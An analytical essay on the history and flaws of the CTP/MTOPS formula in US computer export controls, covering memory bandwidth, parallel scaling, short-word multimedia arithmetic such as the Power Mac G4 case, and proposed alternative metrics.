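The 0.75 factor for shared memory is older than CTP, since the rule for the processing data rate already used it. Lawrence suggested that the regulation should explain the reason for the factor, because otherwise nobody could apply the rule sensibly to a new kind of machine. A draft Defense Department handbook gave a partial explanation, that the formula assumed memory fast enough to keep every processor running at full speed. This makes the factor harder to interpret, because if memory never slows the processors, the 25% reduction must represent some other loss.

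The drafters of CTP departed from earlier practice in their treatment of separate memories, and from the advice the export office had received. In April 1988 six specialists from the national laboratories, NASA and the National Bureau of Standards met to consider how the office should rate computers. Bailey, Brooks and colleagues (1988) reported in *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* that past evaluations had deducted 25 per cent for losses from shared memory and nothing for separate memories. They acknowledged that this could be unfair to separate-memory machines, which can be very hard to program well. Most of the committee nevertheless wanted to drop the shared-memory deduction too, and for three of their four proposed tests they would have multiplied the result for one processor by the number of processors.

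They argued that the exporting government should assume an adversary will get the best performance the machine can give, because a foreign buyer picks a computer to suit its problem and the government seldom knows what that problem is. Processors with separate memories can reach that best case, since 256 copies of a program, each working in its own memory, can each run as fast as a single copy would alone. On this reasoning the 256 processors would rate 256 × 350 = 89,600 MTOPS, however they were connected. Two members were uncomfortable with this because the best case might be too rare to be a realistic guide. They would have preferred to run a copy of the test on every processor at the same time and measure the result.

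CTP did the opposite. It kept the 25 per cent deduction for shared memory and added a deduction for separate memories that started at 25 per cent and rose to 70 per cent, before any reduction for slow channels. The most likely reason is that most programs cannot easily keep large numbers of processors busy. But that would apply to shared memory too, so it is odd that the deduction grows with the size of the machine only when the memories are separate.

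The drafters had no established theory from which to take their numbers. In *On the Performance Evaluation and Analytic Modeling of Shared-Memory Computers*, Nechvatal (1988) surveyed the mathematical models of the time for the export office and could not establish that they predicted the performance of real machines. Most modellers assumed that processors request data from memory at random and independently of one another, largely because this made the mathematics manageable. Few showed that their results held for even one real program on one real machine.

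The simplest model in his survey shows what a calculated loss would have looked like. Suppose that memory consists of m separate modules and that, in every cycle, each of p processors sends a request to a module picked at random. A module can serve one request at a time. If nothing else gets in the way, the average number of requests served in a cycle is

m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^p)

With two processors and two modules this comes to 1.5, or 75 per cent of the requests. With eight of each it is 66 per cent, and with 256 of each, 63 per cent. The match with 0.75 in the smallest case is probably a coincidence, and Nechvatal doubted the value of results that rest on such strong assumptions. Still, the loss in this model depends on the number of processors and modules, neither of which affects the 0.75 in CTP.

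A better model would not have removed the committee's difficulty, because the loss depends on the program as well as the machine. Lyon (1989), in *Hybrid Structures for Simple Computer Performance Estimates*, noted that a government controlling an export knows for certain only the machine's architecture and operating system. He also cited an array of processors whose execution speed varied by a factor of ten, depending on whether the data was in the processors' own memories or had to be fetched from elsewhere. A fixed coefficient gives such a machine the same rating in both cases.

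## Memory, interconnect and sustained performance

CTP rates a single arithmetic unit as if it were busy in every cycle, and it deducts at most a quarter when units share memory. Real programs can lose much more. In the 1990s, a scientific program might run at nearly a computer's peak performance or at less than a tenth of it, depending mostly on how it used its data.

Dongarra (1997), in *Performance*, calls peak performance "sort of a speed of light" because the manufacturer guarantees only that no program will exceed it. He adds that programmers once had to go out of their way to write a matrix routine that ran much below top speed, but that this was no longer true of newer, more exotic designs. If he is right, peak rates were becoming a poorer guide to performance at about the time the allies adopted a rating that starts from them.

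### Waiting for memory

Take a loop that calculates a = b + s × c over long rows of 64-bit numbers. The constant s stays in a register inside the processor. Each step does one multiplication and one addition, reads a number from b and another from c, and writes one to a. Each number is 8 bytes, so the processor moves 24 bytes for every 2 operations.

Now take two versions of the 200 MHz processor from the earlier examples, which has a peak of 400 million FLOP/s. The first has a memory that can move 300 MB/s:

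300 / 24 = 12.5 million steps a second, or 25 million FLOP/s

The memory of the second can move 4,800 MB/s:

4,800 / 24 = 200 million steps a second, or 400 million FLOP/s

The first processor runs at a sixteenth of its peak, and the second reaches its peak if it fetches the numbers for later steps while working on the current one. Both are rated at 350 MTOPS because the engineer times operations between registers, after the data have arrived.

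A faster clock would widen the gap between rating and speed. At 400 MHz, the first processor would be rated at 700 MTOPS but would still run the loop at 25 million FLOP/s. CTP adds up speeds, but McCalpin (2003), in *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*, argues that a composite measure has to add up times, because one that adds up speeds does not account for diminishing returns.

Engineers use this loop, called STREAM Triad, as a standard test of memory bandwidth. It is a harsh test because it uses each number only once, and McCalpin, who worked at IBM, treats it as the lower limit of a processor's useful speed. Some machines still had enough bandwidth for it, such as the Cray T90, a vector supercomputer built to apply one instruction to long rows of numbers. *The Cray Y-MP T90 (Triton)*, a technical description, gives each processor a peak of 1.818 billion FLOP/s and a memory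 bandwidth of 21.8 billion bytes a second, which provides the 12 bytes per operation that the loop needs. According to the same description, Cray's machines were the only ones of the time whose memory seemed fast enough for vector processors.

Fast memory didn't guarantee peak speed either. *CRAY T90 vs. Tera MTA*, a comparison of two supercomputers, puts a T90 processor at 400 to 800 million FLOP/s in "good" user programs, or 22 to 44 per cent of its peak.

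Most parallel computers of the later 1990s used microprocessors, which rely on a cache to make up for slower main memory. A program that keeps reusing the same numbers can hold them in the cache and rarely has to wait for memory, but other programs benefit little. *Benchmarks of Vector and RISC/cache-based parallel supercomputers*, from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, reports that a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, ran on a Cray T3E-900 at a thirteenth of the machine's peak speed. The laboratory attributed this to limited bandwidth between processors and memory, and said the result was common on parallel computers with caches. The vector machines did not have this bottleneck.

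How much memory traffic does an ordinary program generate? McCalpin estimated it from 939 published results of SPECfp_rate2000, a suite of scientific programs that a computer runs in several copies at once. His model says that the average operation takes

1/peak + x/bandwidth

where x is the number of bytes that the processor fetches from main memory per operation. The best fit was 0.80 bytes for machines with small caches and 0.16 for machines with caches of about 12 megabytes or more. With these values the model predicted results to within about 16 per cent. This flatters it somewhat, since McCalpin chose the values to fit the same results and used one program from the suite to stand in for memory bandwidth. But even a rough value of x is far below the 12 bytes that the loop needs.

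With these values, the model gives a much smaller difference between the two 350-MTOPS processors. With small caches, the processor with slow memory runs at 194 million FLOP/s and the one with fast memory at 375 million, 1.9 times as fast. With large caches, the speeds are 330 and 395 million, a ratio of 1.2. So the same omission from the formula can cause an error of 20 per cent or a factor of 16, depending on the program.

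### Waiting for other processors

When processors divide a job between them, they have to exchange results. The time this takes depends on how much data they send and how many messages they split it into. A few long messages use the full speed of a channel, but with many short ones the processors spend most of their time waiting for each message to start arriving.

McCalpin illustrates this with two IBM machines, a cluster of p655 servers and a single large p690 whose processors share memory. He assumes a fluid-dynamics program that needs 2 bytes from memory and 0.1 bytes from other processors for every operation. With long messages, the cluster runs at 45 billion FLOP/s and the p690 at 23 billion. With short messages, the cluster drops to 13 billion and the p690 only to 21 billion. A change in the program can therefore reverse the order of the two machines, though McCalpin warns that his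 values are for illustration only.

CTP's connection factor, k, would not have reflected this difference even without its 20 MB/s cap. It is based on the channels' maximum data rate, which matters for long messages, and has no term for the delay before a message arrives.

### Work that cannot be divided

Some steps of a program have to happen one after another, however many processors are available. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the consequence. If a fraction f of the work cannot be divided, N processors run the program faster than one processor by a factor of

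1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

With 256 processors and 1 per cent of indivisible work, the factor is 72. With 5 per cent it is under 19.

This can be compared with the ratings that CTP gives. In the earlier examples, CTP rated 256 processors at 220 times the rating of one if they shared memory, and at 103 times if they had separate memories and channels of at least 20 MB/s. A program would run 103 times as fast on 256 processors if just under 0.6 per cent of its work could not be divided among them. The drafters' coefficients for separate memories therefore fit a program that divides very well, though such a program is possible.

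On larger machines, the rating rises faster than the program's speed. With 512 processors, the same program would run 129 times as fast as on one, but the rating would be 180 times that of one processor. The program could never run more than about 173 times as fast, however many processors were added, whereas each additional processor adds 0.30 to the sum of the coefficients, which has no upper limit.

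Programmers could reduce the indivisible share, but PPPL notes that large, complex programs often took a lot of work before they used many processors efficiently. Some applications could not run on several connected computers at all. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of computer export controls, describes these as programs, many of them real-time, that process very large arrays of closely linked data. A buyer who needs to run such an application gains little from a machine whose high rating comes from many slow processors.

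### Ratings beside measured speeds

LINPACK, the benchmark behind the Top500 list of supercomputers, is close to the opposite of the Triad loop. It solves a large system of linear equations, which for n equations takes about 2n³/3 operations on n² numbers. With 10,000 equations that comes to nearly 6,700 operations for every number in the matrix, so a well-written program can do a great deal of work on each piece of data before fetching the next. Parallel.ru's *Top500*, a copy of the list, includes these machines from the late 1990s, with speeds in millions of FLOP/s:

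| Machine | Processors | Peak | LINPACK | LINPACK as a share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC SX-4/128M4 | 128 | 256,000 | 244,000 | 95% |
| Fujitsu Numerical Wind Tunnel | 167 | 281,000 | 229,700 | 82% |
| Hitachi SR2201/1024 | 1,024 | 307,000 | 232,400 | 76% |

The list does not give export ratings, but the formula gives a rough one for the Hitachi. If each processor had its own memory, fast channels, and an adder and a multiplier that contributed equally to its peak of 300 million FLOP/s, its rating is 150 × 1.75 = 262.5 MTOPS. The coefficients for 1,024 processors add up to 333.85, so the machine rates about 88,000 MTOPS, or somewhat more if its integer units are counted. Its LINPACK speed, in millions of FLOP/s, was about two and a half times that rating.

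Such a machine could therefore exceed its CTP rating. The falling coefficients had cut the rating to 29 per cent of peak, as if large machines with separate memories always wasted most of their capacity, but this one reached three-quarters of its peak on LINPACK.

For the Fourier transform at Princeton, the rating errs in the opposite direction. PPPL gives the T3E-900 a peak of 900 billion FLOP/s, which implies about a thousand processors. If these also had separate memories, the rating would again be about 29 per cent of peak, and a program that reached a thirteenth of peak would run at roughly a quarter of the rating. The ratio of measured speed to rating therefore differs about tenfold between the two programs, although the machines are broadly similar. Most of that difference comes from the programs, so no figure calculated from hardware alone could have reflected it.

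*Building on the Basics* uses a published rating of 21,125 MTOPS for the 16-processor Cray C90. The machine's clock cycle was 4.1 nanoseconds. If each processor could finish four floating-point operations per cycle, as the T90's could, the C90's peak with every adder and multiplier busy was about 15,600 million FLOP/s, and its rating was 35 per cent higher. The floating-point units alone would account for only about 11,800 MTOPS. The rest presumably came from units for whole numbers and logic, which the formula also counts.

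This result is awkward for CTP when compared with the Hitachi's. CTP rated the vector machine, which had the fast memory that real programs needed, above its peak, and the machine with a thousand small processors far below its peak. That order may have been sensible, but the formula didn't measure anything about either machine's memory.

### The 1997 meeting and the auditors' criticism

Specialists met in December 1997, under the auspices of the Defense Department, to decide whether MTOPS was good enough to compare current and future computers. According to GAO, they attributed the factor-of-two difference between delivered and calculated performance to the wide range of designs in use.

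GAO reports the conclusion without identifying the machines or programs behind it, so the factor of two could mean either of two things. Computers may have run at anywhere from half to double their ratings, in which case two with equal ratings could differ by a factor of four, or two such computers may have differed by a factor of two at most. Either is plausible for a mixture of ordinary programs. McCalpin's model gives an estimate close to the lower figure, a ratio of 1.9 between processors with equal ratings and small caches, although the memory speeds in that example were chosen for easy arithmetic. The range was clearly wider for a single program.

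Three years later GAO went further and called MTOPS unreliable because it depended "heavily, if not exclusively" on the clock rate. GAO said it did not account for memory retrieval times, the way computers are interconnected, or the speed of the internal bus, which carries data between the processor and main memory. GAO based this on analyses and statements by officials of the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments and by industry representatives. The companies had an interest in weakening the rules, but the officials who administered them agreed with the criticism.

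Among processors of one design, the MTOPS rating is proportional to clock speed. Intel's Pentium Gold chips, for example, all have ratings 54.5 times their clock speed. This proportion doesn't hold between designs, because the rating also depends on word length, the number of computing elements and how much each completes in a cycle. The Xeon Phi 7290F has a slower clock than the Pentium Gold 6405U, but its rating is 26 times as high.

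GAO was right about memory. The formula had no term for the bus, and it did not adjust for memory bandwidth apart from the small concession for machines of up to 194 MTOPS with a single channel to memory. A manufacturer could spend heavily on faster memory, as Cray did, without changing the rating.

The complaint about interconnection is too strong, because CTP did measure it through the factor k, which lowered the rating of a machine with slow channels. By 2000, however, the cap on k was so low that the factor is unlikely to have distinguished many serious machines.

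The wider export controls covered some of these features even where the CTP rating did not. They applied to fast links between computers and to the custom-made memory interfaces of vector machines, according to a Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives. Officials could therefore restrict unusually fast memory without changing CTP, at least where it counted as a separate product.

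### How the Stanford studies used the rating

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned *Building on the Basics* before they changed the thresholds in January 1996, and GAO describes the study as a key element in that decision. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had about three months for the work. They interviewed people who ran military and scientific programs, drew on Defense Department records of some 700 applications, and tried to find a threshold high enough to be enforceable but low enough to protect important uses.

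They described CTP as a function of processing rates, word length and, "to a lesser extent", internal bandwidth. They also noted that setting a threshold in MTOPS assumed that computing speed was the most important property of a computer for the applications that mattered, and that a single number could measure it adequately.

Some applications, such as the command-and-control systems that commanders use to follow and direct a battle, depend on communication between computers, which CTP did not reflect. The study concluded that export controls left many such applications essentially uncovered, and that the government should not delude itself that the policy was holding them back. It also predicted that CTP would become less useful for separating the computers that could and should be controlled from the rest. A single metric was particularly unsuited to networks of computers.

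Even so, the study had to state every application's needs in MTOPS because the rules used that unit. The researchers asked practitioners for the smallest computer configuration that could do the job, then looked up its CTP. This shortcut is sensible, but the resulting figure may not apply to machines with a different balance of processor and memory speed. If an aircraft designer needed a C90 for its fast memory, the study would list the application at 21,125 MTOPS, but a cluster of microprocessors with the same rating might be useless for it. The figure could also be too high if an application ran on the C90 only because the laboratory owned one, although the researchers tried to avoid this by asking for the minimum configuration rather than the machine in use.

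The study used this method to identify one group of applications that started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. These figures match the 1996 thresholds for civilian buyers in tier 3 and for all buyers in tier 2. GAO says officials used the study's findings to set the thresholds, so any error in converting a program's needs into MTOPS may have carried over into the rules.

In 1998, GAO criticized the study for giving no empirical evidence that computers below certain levels were uncontrollable, and for not assessing what countries such as China could do with them. GAO added in a footnote that a higher MTOPS figure indicated greater raw performance, but not how a given machine would perform on a given application.

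*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, concluded that export controls on hardware were still viable, although much weaker than before. According to GAO's 2000 report, the three cautioned that MTOPS were "only rough indicators" of the performance an application required. A problem that had run on a machine with a certain rating might not run on every machine with a higher rating, and it might run on one with a lower rating. They still used the unit, and the Defense Department took the military sections of the President's reports on the thresholds from their study.

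### How much the errors mattered

A defender of CTP could reply that an export rating only needs to give officials an upper limit on what a buyer could get from the machine, not predict how fast a program will run. The specialists who advised the export office in 1988 had argued for such a limit. On this view, the rating can ignore slow memory that holds a program back. An upper limit can also be calculated without testing the machine.

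The argument supports peak performance better than it supports CTP. The Hitachi could exceed its CTP rating by a factor of two and a half, so the rating was not an upper limit. The C90 could never reach its rating in floating-point arithmetic, so there the limit was loose. The drafters had already tried to allow for what real programs achieve by discounting processors with separate memories, so they had no obvious reason to leave out memory bandwidth, except that including it would have made a complicated formula even more complicated.

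A better defence of CTP is that computers were improving so fast that a twofold error hardly mattered. Between January 1996 and January 2002, the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 doubled about every 15 months on average. A computer that CTP overrated by a factor of two would have needed a licence for roughly 15 months longer than it should have. CTP was accurate enough to distinguish a desktop machine from one of the largest computers in the world.

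Fifteen months was a long time for a company trying to sell a computer close to the threshold. *Building on the Basics* reports that many high-end workstations had a development cycle of 18 to 24 months, and that 70 to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime sales often came in its first two years.

The error was also larger for some designs than for others. Suppose one machine has 64 of the example processors with fast memory, another has 128 with slow memory, and memory bandwidth grows with the number of processors. The first machine rates 19,250 MTOPS and the second 38,450. Under the threshold of 28,000 MTOPS set in August 2000, only the second needs a licence for export to a tier 3 country. McCalpin's model predicts that, with small caches, the two machines run ordinary programs at nearly the same speed, 24,000 and 24,800 million FLOP/s. On the Triad loop, the first machine is eight times as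 fast as the second.

A term for memory bandwidth might have corrected this, but the drafters would have had to choose between peak and sustained bandwidth. *STREAM for T3D*, a 1995 message about tests on another Cray machine, explains that a T3D node's memory could deliver up to 1,200 MB/s, but only for a single clock period. The sustained rate was lower and varied with the program. A specification sheet could correctly have listed the higher figure, but a formula that used it would have rated the machine on a speed no program could sustain.

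## Short-word arithmetic and vector machines

CTP left out memory speed, which scientific programs need, but generously weighted arithmetic on short numbers, which many of those programs cannot use. This mattered little until the late 1990s, when makers of cheap processors began adding multimedia instructions, each of which performs the same operation on several short numbers at once.

Digital images and sound are stored as short numbers. A pixel usually takes 8 bits for each of its three colours, and a sound sample takes 16. A 64-bit register holds eight colour values, so one multimedia instruction can brighten all eight at once, while an ordinary program would handle them one by one. For whole numbers, this needs little extra hardware, because a designer can split a 64-bit adder into eight 8-bit adders, or "lanes", by blocking the carries between adjacent numbers.

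### How a split unit scores

The word-length adjustment, L, is a third plus WL/96. Suppose a unit can perform either one 64-bit operation per cycle or n operations on numbers of 64/n bits. The n short operations score

n × (1/3 + (64/n)/96) = n/3 + 2/3

The unit processes 64 bits whether or not it is split into lanes, and those bits always contribute 2/3 to the score. Each operation also adds a fixed 1/3 regardless of word length, so every additional lane raises the score by 1/3.

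| Operations per cycle | L | Score, floating-point | Score, integer additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 64-bit | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Two 32-bit | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Four 16-bit | 1/2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Eight 8-bit | 5/12 | 3.33 | 1.11 |

The cheap processors of the time had no floating-point numbers shorter than 32 bits, so only the first two floating-point scores applied to them. But eight 8-bit integer additions outscore one 64-bit floating-point addition. Four 16-bit integer multiplications score even higher, at 2, because the score of a separate multiplier is not divided by three. The circuitry of a simple multiplier grows roughly with the square of the word length, so four 16-bit multipliers need about a quarter of the circuitry of one 64-bit multiplier but score twice as much.

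*Category 4* included a weighting that would have avoided this. For special logic processors, which use none of the arithmetic or logic operations listed in the formula, it multiplied the number of results per second by WL/64 and left out L. Eight 8-bit results then count the same as one 64-bit result. Current American rules for AI chips also weight operations in proportion to bit length.

Many multimedia units were also wider than 64 bits. Take a 200 MHz unit that completes four 32-bit floating-point additions in every cycle:

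R = 4 × 200 = 800

TP = 800 × 2/3 = 533

A unit that completes one 64-bit addition per cycle has a TP of 200. Adding the multimedia unit to a processor that has only this adder raises the rating from 200 to 533 + 0.75 × 200 = 683 MTOPS, but the processor still does 200 million 64-bit additions a second.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about 7 decimal digits and a 64-bit one about 16. Physical simulations often need the extra digits because they may repeat their calculations millions of times, and rounding errors build up. A program can imitate longer numbers with pairs of 32-bit ones, but a single addition then takes ten or more operations, which outweighs the speed gained by using shorter numbers.

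### The Power Mac G4

Under this arithmetic, a desktop computer became subject to the export controls in the autumn of 1999. Hoydysh (1999) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Dan Hoydysh* that Apple's new Power Mac G4 rated 2,775 MTOPS with a 450 MHz processor, and that a 500 MHz version due early the next year would rate 3,084. Hoydysh worked for Unisys and spoke for a coalition of manufacturers that included Apple.

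He gave no working, but the figure can be reconstructed. Assume that the chip's vector unit multiplies and adds four pairs of 32-bit numbers in each cycle, and that its ordinary floating-point unit multiplies and adds one pair of 64-bit numbers. That makes four computing elements. The two in the vector unit have a TP of 4 × 450 × 2/3 = 1,200 each, and the two 64-bit elements have 450 each:

1,200 + 0.75 × (1,200 + 450 + 450) = 2,775 MTOPS

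The match is exact, although the sum leaves out the chip's integer units. The match also depends on counting the multiplier and the adder separately, as the American rule required. Counting them together would give 3,075.

Without its vector unit, the same G4 would rate 788 MTOPS, so short-word arithmetic accounts for over 70 per cent of its rating. Short-word arithmetic may account for all of the 1,167 MTOPS that Hoydysh gave for a 500 MHz Pentium III Xeon, since two 32-bit multiplications and two 32-bit additions per cycle produce exactly that figure.

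The server of eight 200 MHz processors from the earlier examples rates 2,450 MTOPS, less than the G4, even though the server's peak in 64-bit arithmetic is 3,200 million FLOP/s and the G4's is 900 million.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which took effect four weeks before Apple introduced the G4, required a company to have a licence to sell a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a tier 3 country. The company could sell one rated up to 12,300 MTOPS to a civilian buyer there without a licence, but a 1997 law required it to notify the government before shipping. If the reconstruction is right, any G4 clocked above 324 MHz exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS threshold.

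Officials had ten days to object after a company gave notice of an export, and they usually didn't. A GAO official told a House Committee on Armed Services hearing that companies had proposed 938 such exports between February 1998 and March 1999, and that the agencies had let 828 go ahead without a licence (*U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports*, 2000). Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told the same hearing that filling in a form and waiting ten days was hardly a burden.

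That was a fair description for a company selling a server to a customer it knew. But the notice had to name the final user, and Apple sold through distributors, who often sold to other distributors. Hoydysh told the committee that Apple was forgoing its tier 3 sales, tens of thousands of machines in one quarter, until the threshold rose. That number comes from an industry lobbyist, but there is other evidence that the controls limited Apple's sales. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January.

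On 23 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration raised the threshold from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS for notifications and for military buyers, but left the formula unchanged. President Clinton had announced the increase the previous July, before the G4's launch, so the G4 did not cause it. The law made him wait 180 days after reporting to Congress, and Hoydysh said the industry had not expected Apple's machine to be ready during the wait.

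Milhollin opposed the increase, citing an Energy Department report that computers of about 4,000 MTOPS would help India, Pakistan and China design nuclear weapons. As multimedia units spread, each MTOPS represented less 64-bit arithmetic, so a fixed threshold became stricter for nuclear simulation. A machine with two 450 MHz G4 processors sharing memory would rate 5,250 MTOPS and have a 64-bit peak of 1,800 million FLOP/s. Thirteen of the 200 MHz processors, which have no multimedia unit, would rate 3,950 MTOPS but have a 64-bit peak of 5,200 million FLOP/s.

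### "Classified as a weapon"

Apple turned the episode into an advertisement. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the television commercial, whose narrator said a personal computer had been "classified as a weapon by the US government" and called Pentium PCs harmless. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeated the story of a ban.

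TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* points out that export law also covered civilian goods that could add to a country's military potential, and that the G4 was one of these. It was neither banned nor classified as a weapon. TechJunkie gives the new threshold as 28,000 MTOPS, but that figure dates from August 2000. By Hoydysh's figures, a server with two 550 MHz Pentium III Xeons rated about 2,400 MTOPS and an IBM desktop with a 700 MHz AMD processor rated 2,130, so both exceeded the same threshold as the G4.

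Apple also had its own definition of a "supercomputer", which was a machine that performs at least a billion floating-point operations a second. The export rule did not use that threshold, and the 450 MHz G4 would not have met it in 64-bit arithmetic.

Even Stephen Bryen, a strong supporter of export controls who had run the Defense Department's technology security office, saw no danger in such machines. He told the Armed Services Committee that trying to control desktop computers was pointless. He wanted tougher controls on large parallel machines, especially those that connected processor and memory tightly, and said MTOPS alone could not distinguish them from other machines.

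### What made vector machines different

Apple's engineers reasonably called the G4's multimedia hardware a vector unit, since it applied one instruction to a row of numbers, but the row was very short. The Bureau of Industry and Security later defined a vector processor as one with instructions for rows of 64-bit floating-point numbers, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers that each held at least 64 such numbers. It added that the multimedia extensions in mass-market chips did not meet this definition. A single register of the minimum size holds 512 bytes, as much as all 32 of the G4's vector registers together.

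Long registers help a processor cope with memory that is slow to respond. A vector processor can request 64 numbers with one instruction and work on the previous 64 while the new ones arrive. It waits for memory once per 64 numbers instead of once for every one or two. This only works if the memory can supply numbers as fast as the processor uses them, as Cray's could.

One processor of the Cray T90 has a peak of 1,818 million FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. It completes two additions and two multiplications per cycle, so its adder and multiplier each have a TP of 909, and together they rate 909 × 1.75 = 1,591 MTOPS. Its units for whole numbers and logic would raise this. If they added as large a share as they seem to have added on the C90, the total would be about 2,850 MTOPS, within 3 per cent of the 450 MHz Power Mac's rating.

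Power Mac prices started at $1,599 (Apple, 2000). The T90 processor had twice the desktop's 64-bit peak, and its lead was much larger on programs limited by memory. A typical desktop memory connection in 1999 was 64 bits wide and ran at 100 MHz, so it carried at most 800 MB/s. That is enough for 67 million FLOP/s on the Triad loop. The T90 had enough bandwidth to run the loop at its peak speed, 27 times as fast.

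Officials cared about vector machines partly because of this performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide calls them the acknowledged leaders in efficiency across the widest range of applications. They were also easier to control, because a few companies built them to order, while anyone could buy a microprocessor. Bryen's description of the dangerous machine only partly fits them. He too singled out the connection to memory, but he was thinking of computers with tens or hundreds of processors, and by 1999 those processors were often ordinary microprocessors.

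### The verdict of 2006

In the rule that replaced CTP, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) concluded that counting short-word operations overstated the scientific capability of computers built from cheap microprocessors "by as much as a factor of two". The bureau wrote that CTP did not adequately distinguish these computers from vector machines and "arguably" underrated vector machines relative to collections of ordinary processors. It based its review on a 2004 assessment by the Defense and Energy Departments that included benchmark tests.

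The G4's vector unit multiplied its rating by three and a half. The bureau's factor of two is lower, possibly because the bureau was describing the chips of 2006 and including their integer units. By then, many chips could also use their multimedia registers for 64-bit numbers. A 128-bit register holds four 32-bit numbers or two 64-bit ones. Four 32-bit operations score 2.67 and two 64-bit operations score 2, so the 32-bit score is only a third higher.

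CTP arguably underrated vector machines, but only in comparison with cheap processors. It rated the C90 above its floating-point peak, and because the processors of such machines shared memory, they kept the coefficient of 0.75 instead of falling to 0.30. But CTP raised the ratings of cheap processors for short-word arithmetic and did not raise those of vector machines for their memory. The formula that replaced CTP weights vector processors more heavily to correct for this.

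Industry had a stake in the new formula, and company representatives sat on the committee that developed it. The bureau wanted to treat competing chip designs evenly. Under the old formula, a manufacturer whose chip had a wide multimedia unit, such as Apple's supplier, was at a disadvantage against one whose chip was just as fast at 64-bit work but had no such unit. Despite industry's interest, the arithmetic above supports the criticism of the old formula.

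### Work that needs only short numbers

The drafters of CTP had reason to count short operations, because some of the uses that worried governments consisted mostly of them. *Category 4* listed digital signal processors and equipment for signal processing and image enhancement among the computers it controlled. Such equipment finds faint echoes in radar or sonar recordings, or sharpens satellite photographs.

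The data in this work start out short. The same chapter controlled certain computers with at least 32 channels for converting electrical signals into numbers, if the converters had a resolution of at least 14 bits plus a sign and made at least 200,000 conversions a second. A 15-bit number fits into a 16-bit word, and more digits would mostly record noise. Suppose that each of the 32 channels delivers 200,000 numbers a second and that a filter needs 100 multiplications for each:

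32 × 200,000 × 100 = 640 million multiplications a second

A 200 MHz processor that multiplies one pair of numbers per cycle performs 200 million multiplications per second, too few for some equipment to work. If the processor can multiply four 16-bit pairs per cycle, it performs 800 million per second, which can be enough. A formula that counted only 64-bit arithmetic would not capture this difference.

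The G4's rating looks much more reasonable on this kind of task. Apple claimed in February 2000 that its new 500 MHz model ran programs such as the image editor Adobe Photoshop over 50 per cent faster than PCs with an 800 MHz Pentium III. The G4 rated 3,084 MTOPS. If the Pentium's rating rose in proportion to clock speed, an 800 MHz chip would have rated 1,867 MTOPS, making the G4's rating 65 per cent higher. That is close to Apple's figure, but the evidence is weak because Apple presumably picked tests that suited its machine.

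Short-word arithmetic is also used to break codes, and Apple named cryptography among the tasks that its vector unit sped up. This use is a weaker reason to count short-word operations in CTP, because exporters of equipment with cryptographic functions also had to check the equipment against a separate chapter of the regulations.

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that counting short operations brought "no offsetting benefit to national security". Short-word arithmetic had become ubiquitous in low-cost processors, so a licence requirement could no longer keep it from anyone. In 1991, when the allies adopted the formula, fast computers for radar and image processing were still specialised equipment, so counting short operations was reasonable. The mistake was to put them in the same total as 64-bit arithmetic. An official who saw 2,775 MTOPS on a form could not tell whether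 the buyer was getting a fast machine for processing photographs or for simulating explosions.

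## The alternatives to MTOPS and what each required

The specialists who met in December 1997 thought the MTOPS formula still worked for a single computing element and needed only modest refinements for machines with many. They also wanted officials to re-examine any such measure every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts were telling GAO that the Commerce Department needed to replace MTOPS, but they did not agree on a successor. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a panel of industry and government representatives that advised the department, examined three candidates. GAO collected several more from the weapons laboratories, the Defense Department and computer companies.

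Most of the arguments about these proposals come down to four demands on a licensing measure:

1. An exporter can work it out before the sale, from data that it has.
2. Different people get the same answer for the same machine.
3. Designers cannot easily get round it.
4. It tracks the uses that worry governments.

This list organizes the debate, but officials never adopted it as a test. A computer's weight would meet all the requirements they did set, such as independence from software and a single number for each machine, but it would not track the uses of concern. Tracking those uses is the requirement that conflicts most with the others, because the best way to learn what a buyer can do with a machine is to run the buyer's programs on it.

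### Counting processors

The simplest proposal was to count processors. A company might need a licence to sell a computer with eight or more processors to a tier 3 country such as China or India, but not a smaller one. Chip makers would no longer have to calculate a rating for every product. Officials at the Energy Department and on the committee also liked that a limit of eight would not need raising each time chips got faster.

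The same feature makes the count a poor measure of speed. A server with eight of the 200 MHz processors from the earlier examples rates 2,450 MTOPS and would have needed a licence, while a machine with seven of the 6,100-MTOPS chips that manufacturers expected in autumn 2000 would have rated about 42,000 MTOPS and needed none. Committee members told GAO that a count was no more accurate than MTOPS, and that the rule would need exceptions for powerful single processors and unusual designs.

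They also pointed out that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. The Sun Fire T2000, a server that Sun Microsystems sold a few years later, had one chip with eight cores for whole numbers and a single floating-point unit that they all shared, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. An exporter could count that chip as eight processors or one. Each core could start a floating-point addition only once every 26 cycles, so the chip finished at most 8/26 of an addition per cycle. At 1,200 MHz that is 369 million FLOP/s, slightly less than one of the 200 MHz processors, but the server would still have needed a licence under a limit of eight if the exporter counted cores.

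### Watts per MTOPS

The committee also briefly considered power consumption. Japan used a measure of watts per MTOPS, relative to the size of the box that housed the processor, to judge the environmental effects of computers. The committee rejected this measure because two equally fast systems could get different ratios if their boxes, power supplies or disk drives differed.

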